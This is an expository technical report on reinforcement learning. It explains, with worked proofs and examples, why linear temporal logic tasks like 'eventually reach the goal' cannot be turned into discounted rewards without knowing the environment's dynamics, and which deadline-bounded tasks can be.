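# Why temporal-logic tasks cannot be translated into discounted reward without knowing the environment's dynamics

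## What would it mean to translate a temporal-logic task into reward without knowing the environment?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment it does not know beforehand. Designers usually state the agent's task as a reward, a number the agent receives after each step. The agent learns to maximise the sum of these rewards over time, with later rewards discounted, meaning that they count for less. Designers can also state a task in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for properties of behaviour over time, such as "eventually reach the goal" or "never enter the danger zone". Computer scientists have used LTL since the 1970s to specify what a correct system should do. Because good learning algorithms exist for rewards, many researchers have tried to translate LTL formulas into rewards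 automatically. Results from 2021 onwards show that for some very simple tasks, no translation into discounted rewards is correct in every environment if the translator does not know the environment's probabilities. The exact scope of these results depends on the definitions of environment, task, reward and translation.

### The environment and what the learner knows

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial state, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This report calls P the dynamics. The support of P is the set of transitions with probability above zero.

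Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give an example with four states in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. In the initial state s0, the agent can take action a1, which leads to the goal s1 or a dead end s3 with probability one half each, or action a2, which always leads to a waiting state s2. From s2, every action leads to the goal with probability ε and otherwise keeps the agent in s2. The agent can never leave s1 or s3.

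A run is an infinite alternating sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule that assigns, to every finite history, a probability for each available action. The probability of any finite stretch of a run is the product, over its steps, of the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability of the next state under the dynamics P. Probabilities for sets of infinite runs follow from these products. Letting the policy use the whole history matters because, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) point out in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, the best policy for an LTL formula generally needs memory, while the current state is enough for an ordinary discounted reward.

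Finally, a labelling function L assigns each state the set of basic propositions that hold there, such as "goal" or "obstacle". LTL formulas refer only to these labels, so the same formula can apply to a warehouse and a maze.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual assumption that the learner knows the states, actions, initial state and labels, but not the transition probabilities P. The learner has only a simulator with two functions. reset() returns the environment to the initial state, and step(a) carries out action a, draws the next state according to P, and returns it. The simulator may be software or a physical robot. In the four-state example, a learner that called step(a1) in s0 many times would find that it reached the goal about half the time. Such estimates improve with more samples, but no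 finite number of samples makes them exact. Rare transitions are especially hard to estimate because they may never appear in the sample. A transition with probability one in a million has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing in ten thousand tries.

### The task in temporal logic

An LTL formula combines basic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators. X φ ("next") holds if φ is true at the next step. F φ ("eventually") holds if φ is true now or at some later step, and G φ ("always") holds if φ is true now and at every later step. ψ U φ ("until") holds if φ is true now or at some later step and ψ is true at every step before then. F and G are shorthand, since F φ means "true U φ" and G φ means ¬F¬φ.

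If a warehouse robot has to carry a box to a target without ever hitting an obstacle, the formula is F target ∧ G ¬obstacle. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should stop at a petrol station exactly once. The formula for this task is (¬petrol) U (petrol ∧ X G ¬petrol), which means that the car eventually reaches a petrol station and, from the next step on, is never at one again. If a patrol robot must keep coming back to a gate, the formula is G F gate, which is true when at every moment another visit still lies ahead. Putting F before G changes the meaning. F G upright, which Yang and colleagues use for the classic control problem of swinging up a pendulum, is true when the pendulum is upright at every step from some moment on.

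Most of the argument in this subject relies on the two simplest patterns. F goal is a reachability task, and G safe ("never leave the safe states") is a safety task.

A run either satisfies a formula or violates it. There is no partial credit, and speed does not count: a run that first reaches the goal at step ten million satisfies F goal just as well as one that gets there at step ten. Since the environment is random, a policy can usually only make satisfaction likely, and so the quantity to maximise is the satisfaction probability:

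J_φ(π) = the probability that a run produced by policy π satisfies φ.

In the four-state example with the task F goal, the policy that starts with a1 satisfies the task with probability 1/2. The policy that starts with a2 may wait in s2 for a long time, but the probability of still being there after n steps is (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero for any ε above zero. It therefore satisfies the task with probability 1, so a2 is the better choice unless ε is exactly zero, in which case a1 is better.

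### Rewards: discounted, averaged and with memory

A reward function R gives a number R(s, a, s′) for each transition. Write r_i for the reward at step i. There are two common ways to turn an infinite stream of rewards into one value for a policy. The discounted reward is the expected value of

r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

where the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward at step 50 counts for about half a percent of what it would count for at step 0. The limit-average reward is the long-run average per step,

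lim inf, as t → ∞, of E[ (r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(t−1)) / t ],

where the lower limit (lim inf) covers policies whose average never settles down.

Suppose that in the four-state example the agent earns 1 for every step in the goal and 0 elsewhere. The limit-average reward is then 1/2 for the a1 policy and 1 for the a2 policy, the same as their satisfaction probabilities. Jothimurugan and colleagues calculate the discounted values as γ/(2(1 − γ)) for a1 and εγ²/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)) for a2. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5 these are 4.5 and about 7.4, so maximising the discounted reward also leads to the right action. But the discounted value of a2 varies with ε, while its satisfaction probability is 1 for any ε above zero.

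A plain reward function has no memory, which many tasks require. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that should fetch coffee and bring it to an office. Entering the office deserves a reward only if the robot has already picked up the coffee, which cannot be determined from its position alone. They solve this with a reward machine, a finite automaton that runs alongside the environment. The version that Alur and colleagues use has a finite set U of machine states, a starting state u_0, an update rule δ_u that computes the next machine state from the current one and the new environment state, and a rule δ_r that assigns a reward function to each machine state. The reward at step i is δ_r(u_i)(s_i, a_i, s_(i+1)). The coffee task needs two working states, "no coffee yet" and "has coffee", and the machine gives a reward only in the second,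 when the robot delivers the coffee.

A reward machine with a single state is an ordinary reward function. With more states, it can give different rewards for the same transition depending on what happened earlier. Its memory is still finite, so it cannot, for example, keep an unlimited count of visits to a place. Both ways of adding up rewards also work for reward machines.

### Why researchers want a translation

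Writing rewards by hand is laborious and easy to get wrong. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute this to rewards having to both specify what the agent should accomplish and guide it while it learns. The designer of the warehouse robot has to decide how many points to deduct for a collision relative to the points given for a delivery, and the task doesn't determine that number. Writing the task as a formula avoids that decision. Alur and colleagues add that engineers can check a finished policy against a formula regardless of how the policy was produced.

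What formulas lack is the stock of algorithms that researchers have built for discounted reward. The best known is Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimate q(s, a) for each state and action: the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, with reward r and new state s′, it moves q(s, a) a little way towards

r + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, a′).

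This update does not use P. The table still converges to the correct values, which give an optimal policy, if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

Discounted reward also allows stronger promises. A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") is a promise of a near-optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that one can compute in advance. For Q-learning in the setting where each round supplies one fresh sample for every state and action, *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) puts the number of samples needed to estimate the whole table to within an error η at the order of

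|S| |A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ η²),

up to logarithmic factors. The formula contains the sizes of the state and action sets, the discount factor and the error, and again no P. It also shows a price for patience: moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by ten thousand.

A correct translation would make all of this available for LTL tasks. The designer would write a formula, a program would turn it into a reward, and an off-the-shelf algorithm would learn a policy from that reward. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* adds that any later improvement in the standard algorithms would then apply to logical tasks without extra work.

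### The definition, and the order of its quantifiers

For the inheritance to work, a policy that is best for the reward must also be best for the formula. Alur and colleagues turn this into a definition. Write Π_opt(M, φ) for the set of policies that are optimal for specification φ in the MDP M. An optimality-preserving specification translation is a computable function that takes the states, the actions, the initial state, the labels and a specification φ, and returns a new specification φ′ such that, for all transition functions P,

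Π_opt(M, φ′) ⊆ Π_opt(M, φ),

where M is the MDP with those states, actions and labels and with dynamics P. When the target is discounted reward, φ′ is a pair: a reward machine and a discount factor γ.

The definition is lenient in some respects. The translation may tailor its reward to the particular states and labels, so a warehouse and a maze can have different rewards. Every policy that maximises the reward must be optimal for the formula, but the reverse need not hold. If ten policies are optimal for the formula, the reward may favour only the two fastest. The definition also places no condition on policies that are merely close to optimal for the reward.

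Its strictness lies in the words "for all P". Since the learner does not know the dynamics, the translation cannot use them, and its output has to be right whatever they turn out to be. Spelled out, the requirement is:

for every choice of states, actions, labels and formula, *there is* a reward machine and a γ such that, *for every* P, the reward-optimal policies are optimal for the formula.

The designer chooses the reward machine and the discount factor γ before knowing the dynamics P, so a single choice has to lead to the right policies for every P. The requirement would be much weaker if the designer could choose a different reward machine and γ for each P.

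*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the gap with an agent that should reach a goal without touching a bad state on the way (¬bad U goal). Action a1 leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a2 leads to the goal along a path with no bad states with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it leads to another bad state, where the agent stays forever. The probability of satisfying the task is 0 for a1 and 1 − p for a2, so a2 is the right choice for every p below 1.

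Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, subtracts a penalty r for each step in a bad state, and sets γ = 0.8. If p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes a2 the better action. If p = 0.3, no penalty does, and a2 is favoured only when r is below −0.48, which means rewarding the agent for collisions. This happens because the penalty applies to discounted time in bad states. The expected discounted penalty is 0.8r for a1 and 4pr for a2, so once p exceeds 0.2, a heavier penalty reduces the value of a2, the right action, more than that of a1. Below 0.2, the penalty has to exceed 0.8p/(1 − 5p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0.2.

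The boundary lies at p = 1 − γ, so changing the discount factor moves it. With γ = 0.5, for instance, a penalty above 0.375 works for p = 0.3. Every p below 1 therefore has some pair of r and γ that works, but no single pair works for all of them. In this environment, rewards of this form meet the weak requirement but fail the strong one.

This failure does not settle whether a translation exists, because the designer picked a poor kind of reward. A reward machine can track whether the agent has touched a bad state and give a reward of 1 at the goal only if it has not. Then a1 yields nothing and a2 yields 0.64(1 − p) at γ = 0.8, so a2 is better for every p below 1 without any adjustment to the reward. Littman and colleagues make a similar repair by penalizing only the first visit to a bad state. To show that a task has no translation, one has to rule out every combination of reward machine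 and discount factor. The proof can use any dynamics that the states and actions allow, not just those that differ in the slip probability p.

The weak requirement, by contrast, is almost trivial to meet with reward machines. Someone who knows P can use existing synthesis algorithms to compute an optimal policy for the formula that needs only finite memory. A reward machine can store that memory and give a reward of 1 each time the agent takes the action the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this reward follows the policy, so it is optimal for the formula at any γ. The reward is correct but useless, because the designer has to solve the task before the agent can start to learn it.

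Whether the reward may depend on the environment matters more when rewards are memoryless. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Alice designs a reward and Bob learns from it. Alice's tasks are sets of acceptable policies, or rankings of policies or trajectories, rather than LTL formulas, and the discount factor is part of the environment. The paper proves that for some tasks and some sets of environments with the same states and actions, each environment has a reward that expresses the task, but no single reward expresses it in all of them. In such cases, Alice has to know which environment Bob will be in to choose the reward.

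Several published methods for LTL fall between the trivial construction and a true translation. They fix the form of the reward in advance but leave one number open, usually the discount factor. Alur and colleagues report that for one such method, which also lets the agent track its progress on the formula, every environment has a threshold above which any γ gives the right policies, but the threshold depends on P. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, describe the same obstacle for long-running tasks in general, where the critical discount factor is hard to estimate because it depends on dynamics that the learner does not know. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) mentions a 2019 discounted-reward algorithm that sets the factor by making assumptions about the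 unknown environment. Such methods come with a proof that a good γ exists, but the user has to guess its value. Alur and colleagues proved that even for a task as simple as F goal, no reward machine and discount factor chosen in advance can work for every P, so the guess is unavoidable with discounted reward.

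## Why can no discounted reward stand in for "eventually reach the goal"?

Alur and colleagues prove this with the four-state MDP from the previous section, but leave its probabilities unspecified. Every state except the initial state s0 has only one action, so choosing a policy means choosing between a1 and a2 in s0.

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | a1 | goal s1 with probability p1, dead end s3 with probability 1 − p1 |
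| s0 | a2 | waiting state s2 |
| s2 | the only one | goal with probability q, otherwise s2 again |
| s1 and s3 | the only one | the same state again |

In the original, a2 can also lead to the dead end, but the proof sets that probability to zero. The task is again F goal, which a1 satisfies with probability p1. Action a2 is certain to succeed if q > 0 and never succeeds if q = 0. So a2 is the right choice whenever q > 0 and p1 < 1, and a1 is whenever q = 0 and p1 > 0.

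The theorem negates the definition of a translation, quantifier by quantifier:

for these states, actions and labels, and for *every* reward machine R and discount factor γ, *there is* a transition function P such that some policy that is optimal for (R, γ) is not optimal for F goal.

One can picture an opponent who sees R and γ and then picks p1 and q.

### A reward for arriving

The most obvious reward for F goal is 1 on first arrival at the goal and 0 at every other step. Let γ = 0.99, p1 = 0.9 and q = 0.001. With a1 the agent arrives at step 0 with probability 0.9, so a1 is worth 0.9. With a2 the agent enters the waiting state at step 0 and leaves it at step k with probability q(1 − q)^(k−1), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A reward at step k counts for γ^k, so a2 is worth

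γq + γ²q(1 − q) + γ³q(1 − q)² + … = γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)) = 0.00099 / 0.01099 ≈ 0.09.

An agent that maximises this reward takes a1 and misses the goal in one run out of ten. If it took a2, it would reach the goal with certainty, after 1,000 steps on average.

Increasing the reward at the goal doesn't change which action has the higher value, because it multiplies both values by the same number. Giving a reward of 1 for every step in the goal, as Jothimurugan and colleagues do, also preserves the order, because it makes both values 99 times as large at γ = 0.99. Raising γ to 0.9999 does help, since it brings the value of a2 to about 0.91, just above that of a1. But if q is 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the value of a2 drops to 0.5, and the designer would need a still larger γ.

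A more promising idea is to pay the agent for its patience. Suppose it also receives 0.01 for each step that it stays in the waiting state. If U is the value of being in that state, then

U = q · 1 + (1 − q)(0.01 + 0.99 U),

and the solution is U = 1 for every q. The payment of 0.01 equals 1 − γ, exactly enough to make up for the delay. Since it takes one step to enter the waiting state, a2 is worth 0.99 no matter how long the wait is. With p1 = 0.9 the agent now correctly chooses a2 for every q above zero.

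a2 is also worth 0.99 when q is zero. The agent then chooses a2 and waits forever in a state with no exit, although a1 would have taken it to the goal nine times out of ten. A second failure occurs when p1 = 0.995, because a1 is then worth 0.995 and beats a2, even though a2 is certain to succeed for any q above zero. The designer could shrink the second failure by raising the reward for waiting, but that would make the first one worse.

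### The proof

Alur and colleagues show that no reward machine R and discount factor γ give the right policies for all values of p1 and q. Suppose that some R and γ did. We can assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, because a reward machine contains only finitely many rewards, and adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change which policies are best.

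In the deterministic environment where p1 = 1 and q = 0, only two runs are possible. The agent either goes straight to the goal and stays there, or waits forever. Let G and W be the discounted rewards of these two runs, respectively. Since a1 always succeeds here and a2 never does, G must be strictly larger than W. If they were equal, a2 would also be optimal for the reward. Let ε > 0 be the gap, so G = W + ε.

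Next, find a point after which rewards hardly matter. The rewards from step t onwards can add up to at most γ^t + γ^(t+1) + … = γ^t/(1 − γ). Choose t large enough to make this at most ε/2. Let W_t be the discounted reward that the agent has collected after entering the waiting state and staying there for t further steps. Because no reward is negative, W_t is at most W, and therefore

G ≥ W_t + ε ≥ W_t + γ^t/(1 − γ) + ε/2.

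Now change the probabilities slightly. Make q positive but so small that the chance of leaving the waiting state within t steps, 1 − (1 − q)^t, is at most (1 − γ)ε/8. Then choose p1 below 1 but close enough to 1 that

p1 · G ≥ W_t + γ^t/(1 − γ) + ε/4.

Such a p1 exists because at p1 = 1 the inequality holds with ε/4 to spare.

What are the two actions worth in this new environment? Action a1 is worth at least p1 · G, since the dead end cannot pay less than 0. With a2 there are two cases. The agent may still be waiting after t steps, and then its whole run is worth at most W_t + γ^t/(1 − γ). Or it has left earlier, which happens with probability at most (1 − γ)ε/8. No run can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so the early exits add at most ε/8 to the value. In total a2 is worth at most

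W_t + γ^t/(1 − γ) + ε/8,

which is at least ε/8 less than a1. So a1 is the only optimal policy for the reward. But a1 reaches the goal with probability p1 < 1, and a2 reaches it with probability 1. This contradicts the assumption about R and γ.

For the plain arrival reward at γ = 0.99, the gap ε is 1, and the recipe gives t = 528, a q of about 2.4 in a million and a p1 of 0.75. These choices are much more cautious than necessary. The direct calculation shows that with p1 = 0.9, any q below about 0.09 already makes the agent choose the wrong action.

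The error in this proof may be small, because p1 is close to 1 and an agent that wrongly chooses a1 reduces its chance of reaching the goal by only 1 − p1. In the example with a reward for waiting, G − W is just 0.01, and the mistake reduces that chance by less than one percentage point. A small change to the argument shows that, for any discounted reward, the loss is large in some environment.

When p1 = 1/2 and q = 0, a1 reaches the goal in half of all runs and a2 never does. If a2 is worth at least as much as a1 under the discounted reward, waiting forever is optimal for that reward, and the agent loses 1/2 in satisfaction probability. If a1 is worth more, it is still worth more when q is positive but small enough. The agent then takes a1 even though a2 is certain to succeed eventually, and again loses 1/2. So for every discounted reward, there are dynamics under which a policy that is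 optimal for the reward falls 1/2 short of the best satisfaction probability. The reward for waiting fails at q = 0, where a2 is worth 0.99 and a1 is worth 0.5. The plain arrival reward gives the right choice at q = 0 but the wrong one for positive q up to about 0.01.

### Continuous values and sudden jumps

This shorter argument relies only on the fact that a small change in q changes the discounted value of a2 only slightly. The satisfaction probability lacks this property. With the arrival reward and γ = 0.99, the discounted value and satisfaction probability of a2 compare as follows.

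| q | Average wait in steps | Discounted value | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

As q falls to 0, the discounted value falls gradually to 0, but the satisfaction probability stays at 1 until q reaches 0, then drops to 0. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain that the two differ because a discounted reward depends on when the agent finishes the task, while "eventually" depends only on whether it ever does.

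The discounted value of a fixed policy varies continuously with P, which follows from the same cut-off as in the proof. The expected reward over the first t steps is a finite sum of products of transition probabilities, so it is continuous in P. All later steps together add at most γ^t/(1 − γ), whatever P is. For large enough t, the finite sum is therefore as close as desired to the full value for all P at once, which makes the full value continuous too.

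One can also put a number on it. Suppose that two environments produce the same next state except with probability δ at each step, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If their runs part at step i, the rewards from there on can differ by at most γ^i/(1 − γ). Summing over i, the two values differ by at most

δ(1 + γ + γ² + …)/(1 − γ) = δ/(1 − γ)².

When γ = 0.99 and the best possible run is worth 100, changing a transition probability by one in a million (δ = 0.000001) changes the discounted value by at most 0.01. The same change, from q = 0 to q = 0.000001, raises the satisfaction probability of a2 from 0 to 1.

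*Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) shows that such jumps in satisfaction probability occur even in Markov chains, which are MDPs without any choice of action. In one family of Markov chains, the transition probabilities come arbitrarily close to each other while the satisfaction probabilities still differ by 1. The waiting state alone is an example of such a jump.

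A correct reward must make a1 worth more than a2 at q = 0. By continuity, a1 is still worth more in all environments close enough to that one. But a2 is the right choice in every nearby environment with q > 0 and p1 < 1, so the reward ranks the two actions wrongly there, which proves the theorem.

The bound δ/(1 − γ)² grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 1 continuity fails. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, describe reachability as the γ = 1 case. If a run that first reaches the goal at step k is worth γ^k, then at γ = 1 every successful run is worth 1, and the expected value is the satisfaction probability. Chang and Bansal point out, however, that the standard proof that Q-learning converges needs γ below 1. If the learner could update its whole table with the true probabilities, each update would shrink the largest error in the table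 by at least the factor γ. With γ = 1, that shrinkage is no longer guaranteed. The discounting that this proof relies on therefore also rules out a faithful translation. Chang and Bansal cite the theorem of Alur and colleagues as their reason for learning reachability directly, without an intermediate discounted reward.

### Which rewards and which tasks the proof covers

The proof doesn't rely on the reward machine having finitely many states. As Alur and colleagues note, it therefore also rules out rewards that are any bounded function of the entire history.

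The condition that rewards are bounded is essential. Suppose the agent receives γ^(−k) if it first reaches the goal at step k. The discount multiplies this by γ^k, so the two factors cancel and the reward is effectively undiscounted. Every successful run is then worth exactly 1, and the discounted value equals the satisfaction probability in every environment. But at γ = 0.99, the reward for arriving at step 1,000 would be about 23,000, and rewards for later arrivals would grow without limit. No reward machine can produce these rewards, because it has only finitely many reward values.

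Alur and colleagues add that an easy change to the proof gives the same result for safety. One way is to make s1 a refuge where the agent is safe forever and s3 a danger zone that the agent must never enter. The waiting state is also safe, but at each step the agent moves from it to the danger zone with probability q. With p1 = 1/2 as before, if q = 0, a2 is always safe and a1 is safe half the time, so a correct reward must make a2 worth more. By continuity, a2 is still worth more for some small positive q. But then the agent eventually enters the danger zone from the waiting state with probability 1, so a2 satisfies the task with probability 0, while a1 still satisfies it with probability 1/2.

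For example, let the agent receive 1 for every step that ends in a safe state, with γ = 0.99 and q = 0.001. Action a1 has a value of 50, half of the maximum of 100. Action a2 has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99 · 0.999), or about 91. The agent therefore picks a2, even though it is then certain to end up in the danger zone, after about a thousand steps on average. Discounting puts 99 percent of the total weight on roughly the first 460 steps, so an accident after a thousand steps barely lowers the discounted reward.

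A discounted reward can still be a good approximation in a single known environment. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) considers safety tasks in which the agent can observe only part of the environment's state. It notes that no discounted reward can represent such a task exactly, but proves that a discounted reward can approximate it to any desired accuracy as the discount factor moves towards 1. In the example above, a γ of 0.9995 is enough to make a1 the better action at q = 0.001, but not at q = 0.0001.

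### Knowing which transitions are possible

So far, the opponent could choose between q = 0 and a tiny positive q. In practice, the designer may know which of the two holds. Chatterjee argues that engineers typically know which variables of a system can change in a given state and only have to estimate how likely each change is. That means they know the support of P but not its values.

Several results suggest that knowing the support might be enough. Chatterjee proves that satisfaction probabilities vary continuously among models with the same support, so the jump in the table above cannot occur between two such models. In the four-state MDP, knowing that q is positive solves the problem, because action a2 is then certain to succeed. The designer can give reward 1 for taking a2 and 0 for everything else, which is correct for every p1 and every γ. For limit-average reward, *Reinforcement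 Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows how to use the support alone to build, for any LTL formula, a reward machine that is correct for every P with that support.

For discounted reward, knowing the support is not enough. There seems to be no published proof of this, so one is worked out here. It needs a slightly different waiting state, which the agent can also leave in the wrong direction:

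- with probability qr it moves to the goal,
- with probability q(1 − r) it moves to the dead end,
- with probability 1 − q it stays.

Everything else is as before. The designer knows that p1, q and r all lie strictly between 0 and 1, so they know the support exactly. Here q determines how long the agent waits, and r is the probability that it reaches the goal when the wait ends. Since the agent eventually leaves the waiting state for any positive q, a2 satisfies F goal with probability r. The right choice is therefore a1 if p1 > r and a2 if p1 < r, whatever the value of q.

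Take any bounded reward, with or without memory, and any γ below 1. Let G be the discounted reward of the run that goes straight to the goal with a1, D that of the run that goes straight to the dead end with a1, and W that of the run that takes a2 and waits forever. Action a1 is then worth

p1 · G + (1 − p1) · D = D + p1(G − D).

First, suppose q and r stay fixed while p1 rises from just below r to just above it. The value of a2 doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on p1. The value of a1 must go from below that of a2 to above it, so it must increase with p1, which means G > D.

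Now hold p1 and r fixed and let q go to zero. The agent stays in the waiting state for longer and longer, and by the time it leaves, all remaining rewards are negligible. The value of a2 therefore approaches W, *whatever r is*. This has two consequences:

- When p1 < r, a2 has to be worth more than a1 for every q, so in the limit W is at least D + p1(G − D). Since r can be as close to 1 as one likes, so can p1, and hence W ≥ G.
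- When p1 > r, a1 has to be worth more, so W is at most D + p1(G − D). Here p1 can be as close to 0 as one likes, and hence W ≤ D.

Together these give G ≤ W ≤ D, which contradicts G > D, so no bounded reward with a fixed discount factor is correct for every P with this support.

If we rescale the rewards so that D = 0 and G = 1, a1 is worth exactly p1. When r = 0.9 and p1 = 0.8, the agent should wait, so W must be at least 0.8. When r = 0.1 and p1 = 0.2, it should not wait, so W must be at most 0.2. W cannot meet both conditions, because it is a single number that the designer fixed before knowing r or p1.

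Chatterjee's continuity result still holds in this example, since the satisfaction probability of a2 stays at r for every positive q. The translation fails because the discounted value of a2 becomes less sensitive to r as q shrinks.

The loss can again be about one half. Keep D = 0 and G = 1. If W is at most 1/2, let p1 be slightly above 1/2, r close to 1 and q very small. Then a1 is worth more, and the agent reaches the goal about half the time, although a2 would have got it there nearly always. If W is above 1/2, let p1 be slightly below 1/2 and r close to 0. Then a2 is worth more for small q, and the agent almost never reaches the goal, although a1 would have got it there nearly half the time. An agent that ignored the reward and chose between a1 and a2 by tossing a coin would reach the goal with probability (p1 + r)/2. Its loss would always be less than 1/2, so the discounted reward is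 no better than the coin in the worst case.

The argument relies on q being arbitrarily small, and knowing which transitions have non-zero probability does not rule that out. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) faces the same difficulty when asking whether samples can establish that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1. In general they cannot, because however many samples are taken, the only transition towards the target may be too rare to appear in them. The problem becomes solvable if we know a positive lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities.

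With such a bound, a discounted reward can also approximate the task well. If the designer knows that q is at least 0.001, the plain arrival reward with γ = 0.99999 makes a2 worth at least 0.99r. The agent then wrongly chooses a1 only if p1 is between 0.99r and r, which lowers its probability of reaching the goal by at most one percentage point.

An exact translation remains impossible even then. Suppose the designer knows that q and r lie in certain intervals well away from 0 and 1, and that p1 can be on either side of r. Since a1 has to be worth less than a2 just below p1 = r and more just above it, a2 must be worth exactly rG + (1 − r)D for every q and r in those intervals. The value of a2 is an average over the step k at which the wait ends, with weights q(1 − q)^(k−1). This average can stay constant over an interval of q only if the values being averaged are all equal, because two power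 series in 1 − q that agree on an interval have the same coefficients. So, for every k, a run that waits until step k must be worth exactly G if it then reaches the goal and exactly D if it then hits the dead end. But these two runs are identical up to step k, so with rewards between 0 and 1 their values can differ by at most γ^k/(1 − γ), which is less than G − D for large k.

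## Which temporal-logic tasks can be translated?

An LTL formula can be translated into discounted reward exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies it. For example, "reach the goal within 100 steps" can be translated because 100 steps are always enough, but "eventually reach the goal" cannot, because it has no such number.

### The hierarchy of LTL formulas

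In 1987 the computer scientists Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted temporal properties into classes according to how they depend on a run's prefixes, meaning its finite beginnings. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) describes the four basic classes as four ways of quantifying over prefixes. Take any property of a finite prefix, such as "its last state has the label a". One can require it of at least one prefix, of all prefixes, of infinitely many, or of all but finitely many. In this example, the four requirements are the formulas F a, G a, G F a and F G a. Yang and colleagues use a version with seven classes:

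| Class | Example | When a run satisfies the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | a ∧ X a | its first H labels meet a condition, for some fixed H |
| Guarantee | F a | at least one prefix has the required property |
| Safety | G a | all prefixes have it |
| Obligation | F a ∧ G b | a logical combination of guarantee and safety conditions holds |
| Recurrence | G F a | infinitely many prefixes have it |
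| Persistence | F G a | all but finitely many prefixes have it |
| Reactivity | G F a ∧ F G b | a logical combination of recurrence and persistence conditions holds |

The guarantee and safety classes both contain the finitary formulas, the obligation class contains guarantee and safety, and the reactivity class contains all the other classes. Every LTL formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula, so the hierarchy covers all of LTL. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) cites this equivalence as an earlier result.

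The warehouse task F target ∧ G ¬obstacle and the task of stopping at a petrol station exactly once are obligation formulas. The patrol task G F gate is a recurrence formula, and the pendulum task F G upright is a persistence formula. None of these four tasks is finitary.

A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H labels of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. H is called the horizon, and for a ∧ X a it is 2. Yang and colleagues note that the finitary formulas are exactly those that are both guarantee and safety formulas. Every run that satisfies a guarantee formula has a finite prefix whose continuations all satisfy it, and every run that violates a safety formula has a finite prefix whose continuations all violate it. So when a formula belongs to both classes, the outcome of every run is certain after finitely many steps.

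It remains to show that the same number of steps is enough to settle the outcome of every run. The prefixes that leave the outcome open form a tree, which has finitely many branches at each point because there are finitely many labels. If the tree contained prefixes of every length, it would contain an infinite path by König's lemma. That path would be a run whose outcome never became certain, which is impossible.

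According to *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025), the finitary properties are also exactly those that can be written with "next" as the only temporal operator. A finitary formula may still contain other operators. For example, a ∧ F a means the same as a, so its horizon is 1. To find the horizon H of a formula, one can compile the formula into a finite automaton. If the formula is finitary, the automaton has no cycles except at its final states, and Yang and colleagues obtain H as the length of the longest path to a final state.

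### Tasks with a deadline

Every finitary formula has a translation. The reward machine reads the labels of the first H states, starting with the label of the initial state, which the designer knows. At step H it gives a reward of 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. At all other steps the reward is 0. A run that satisfies φ is therefore worth γ^H and any other run is worth nothing, so for every policy π and all dynamics P

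discounted reward of π = γ^H · J_φ(π).

Since γ^H is a positive constant, the reward ranks all policies exactly as their satisfaction probabilities do. This is more than the definition of a translation requires, since it also preserves the order of suboptimal policies. The translation works for every γ between 0 and 1.

How much memory the machine needs depends on the formula. For "reach the goal within H steps", it has to count the steps and record whether the agent has arrived, which takes about 2H states. Yang and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the size of the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The formulas can also be long. In plain LTL, "a holds for 100 steps" is a conjunction of 100 terms, with up to 99 "next" operators in front of an a. Yang and colleagues mention several languages that express such tasks more briefly, including Bounded LTL, a 2012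 variant in which every formula is equivalent to a finitary LTL formula.

The reward has to come at the deadline because the discounted value of an earlier reward would depend on when the agent succeeds. Suppose the task is to reach the goal within 100 steps. Action a1 reaches it at step 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a dead end. Action a2 starts a long detour that always reaches the goal at step 90. If the agent receives 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, a1 is worth 0.5 and a2 is worth 0.99^90, or about 0.40, so the agent chooses the action that fails half the time. With a reward of 1 at step 100 instead, a1 is worth 0.18 and a2 is worth 0.37, so the agent chooses a2. A larger γ would also lead the agent to choose a2 in this example, but for any γ, an agent rewarded on arrival will choose a1 if its chance of success is between γ^90 and 1.

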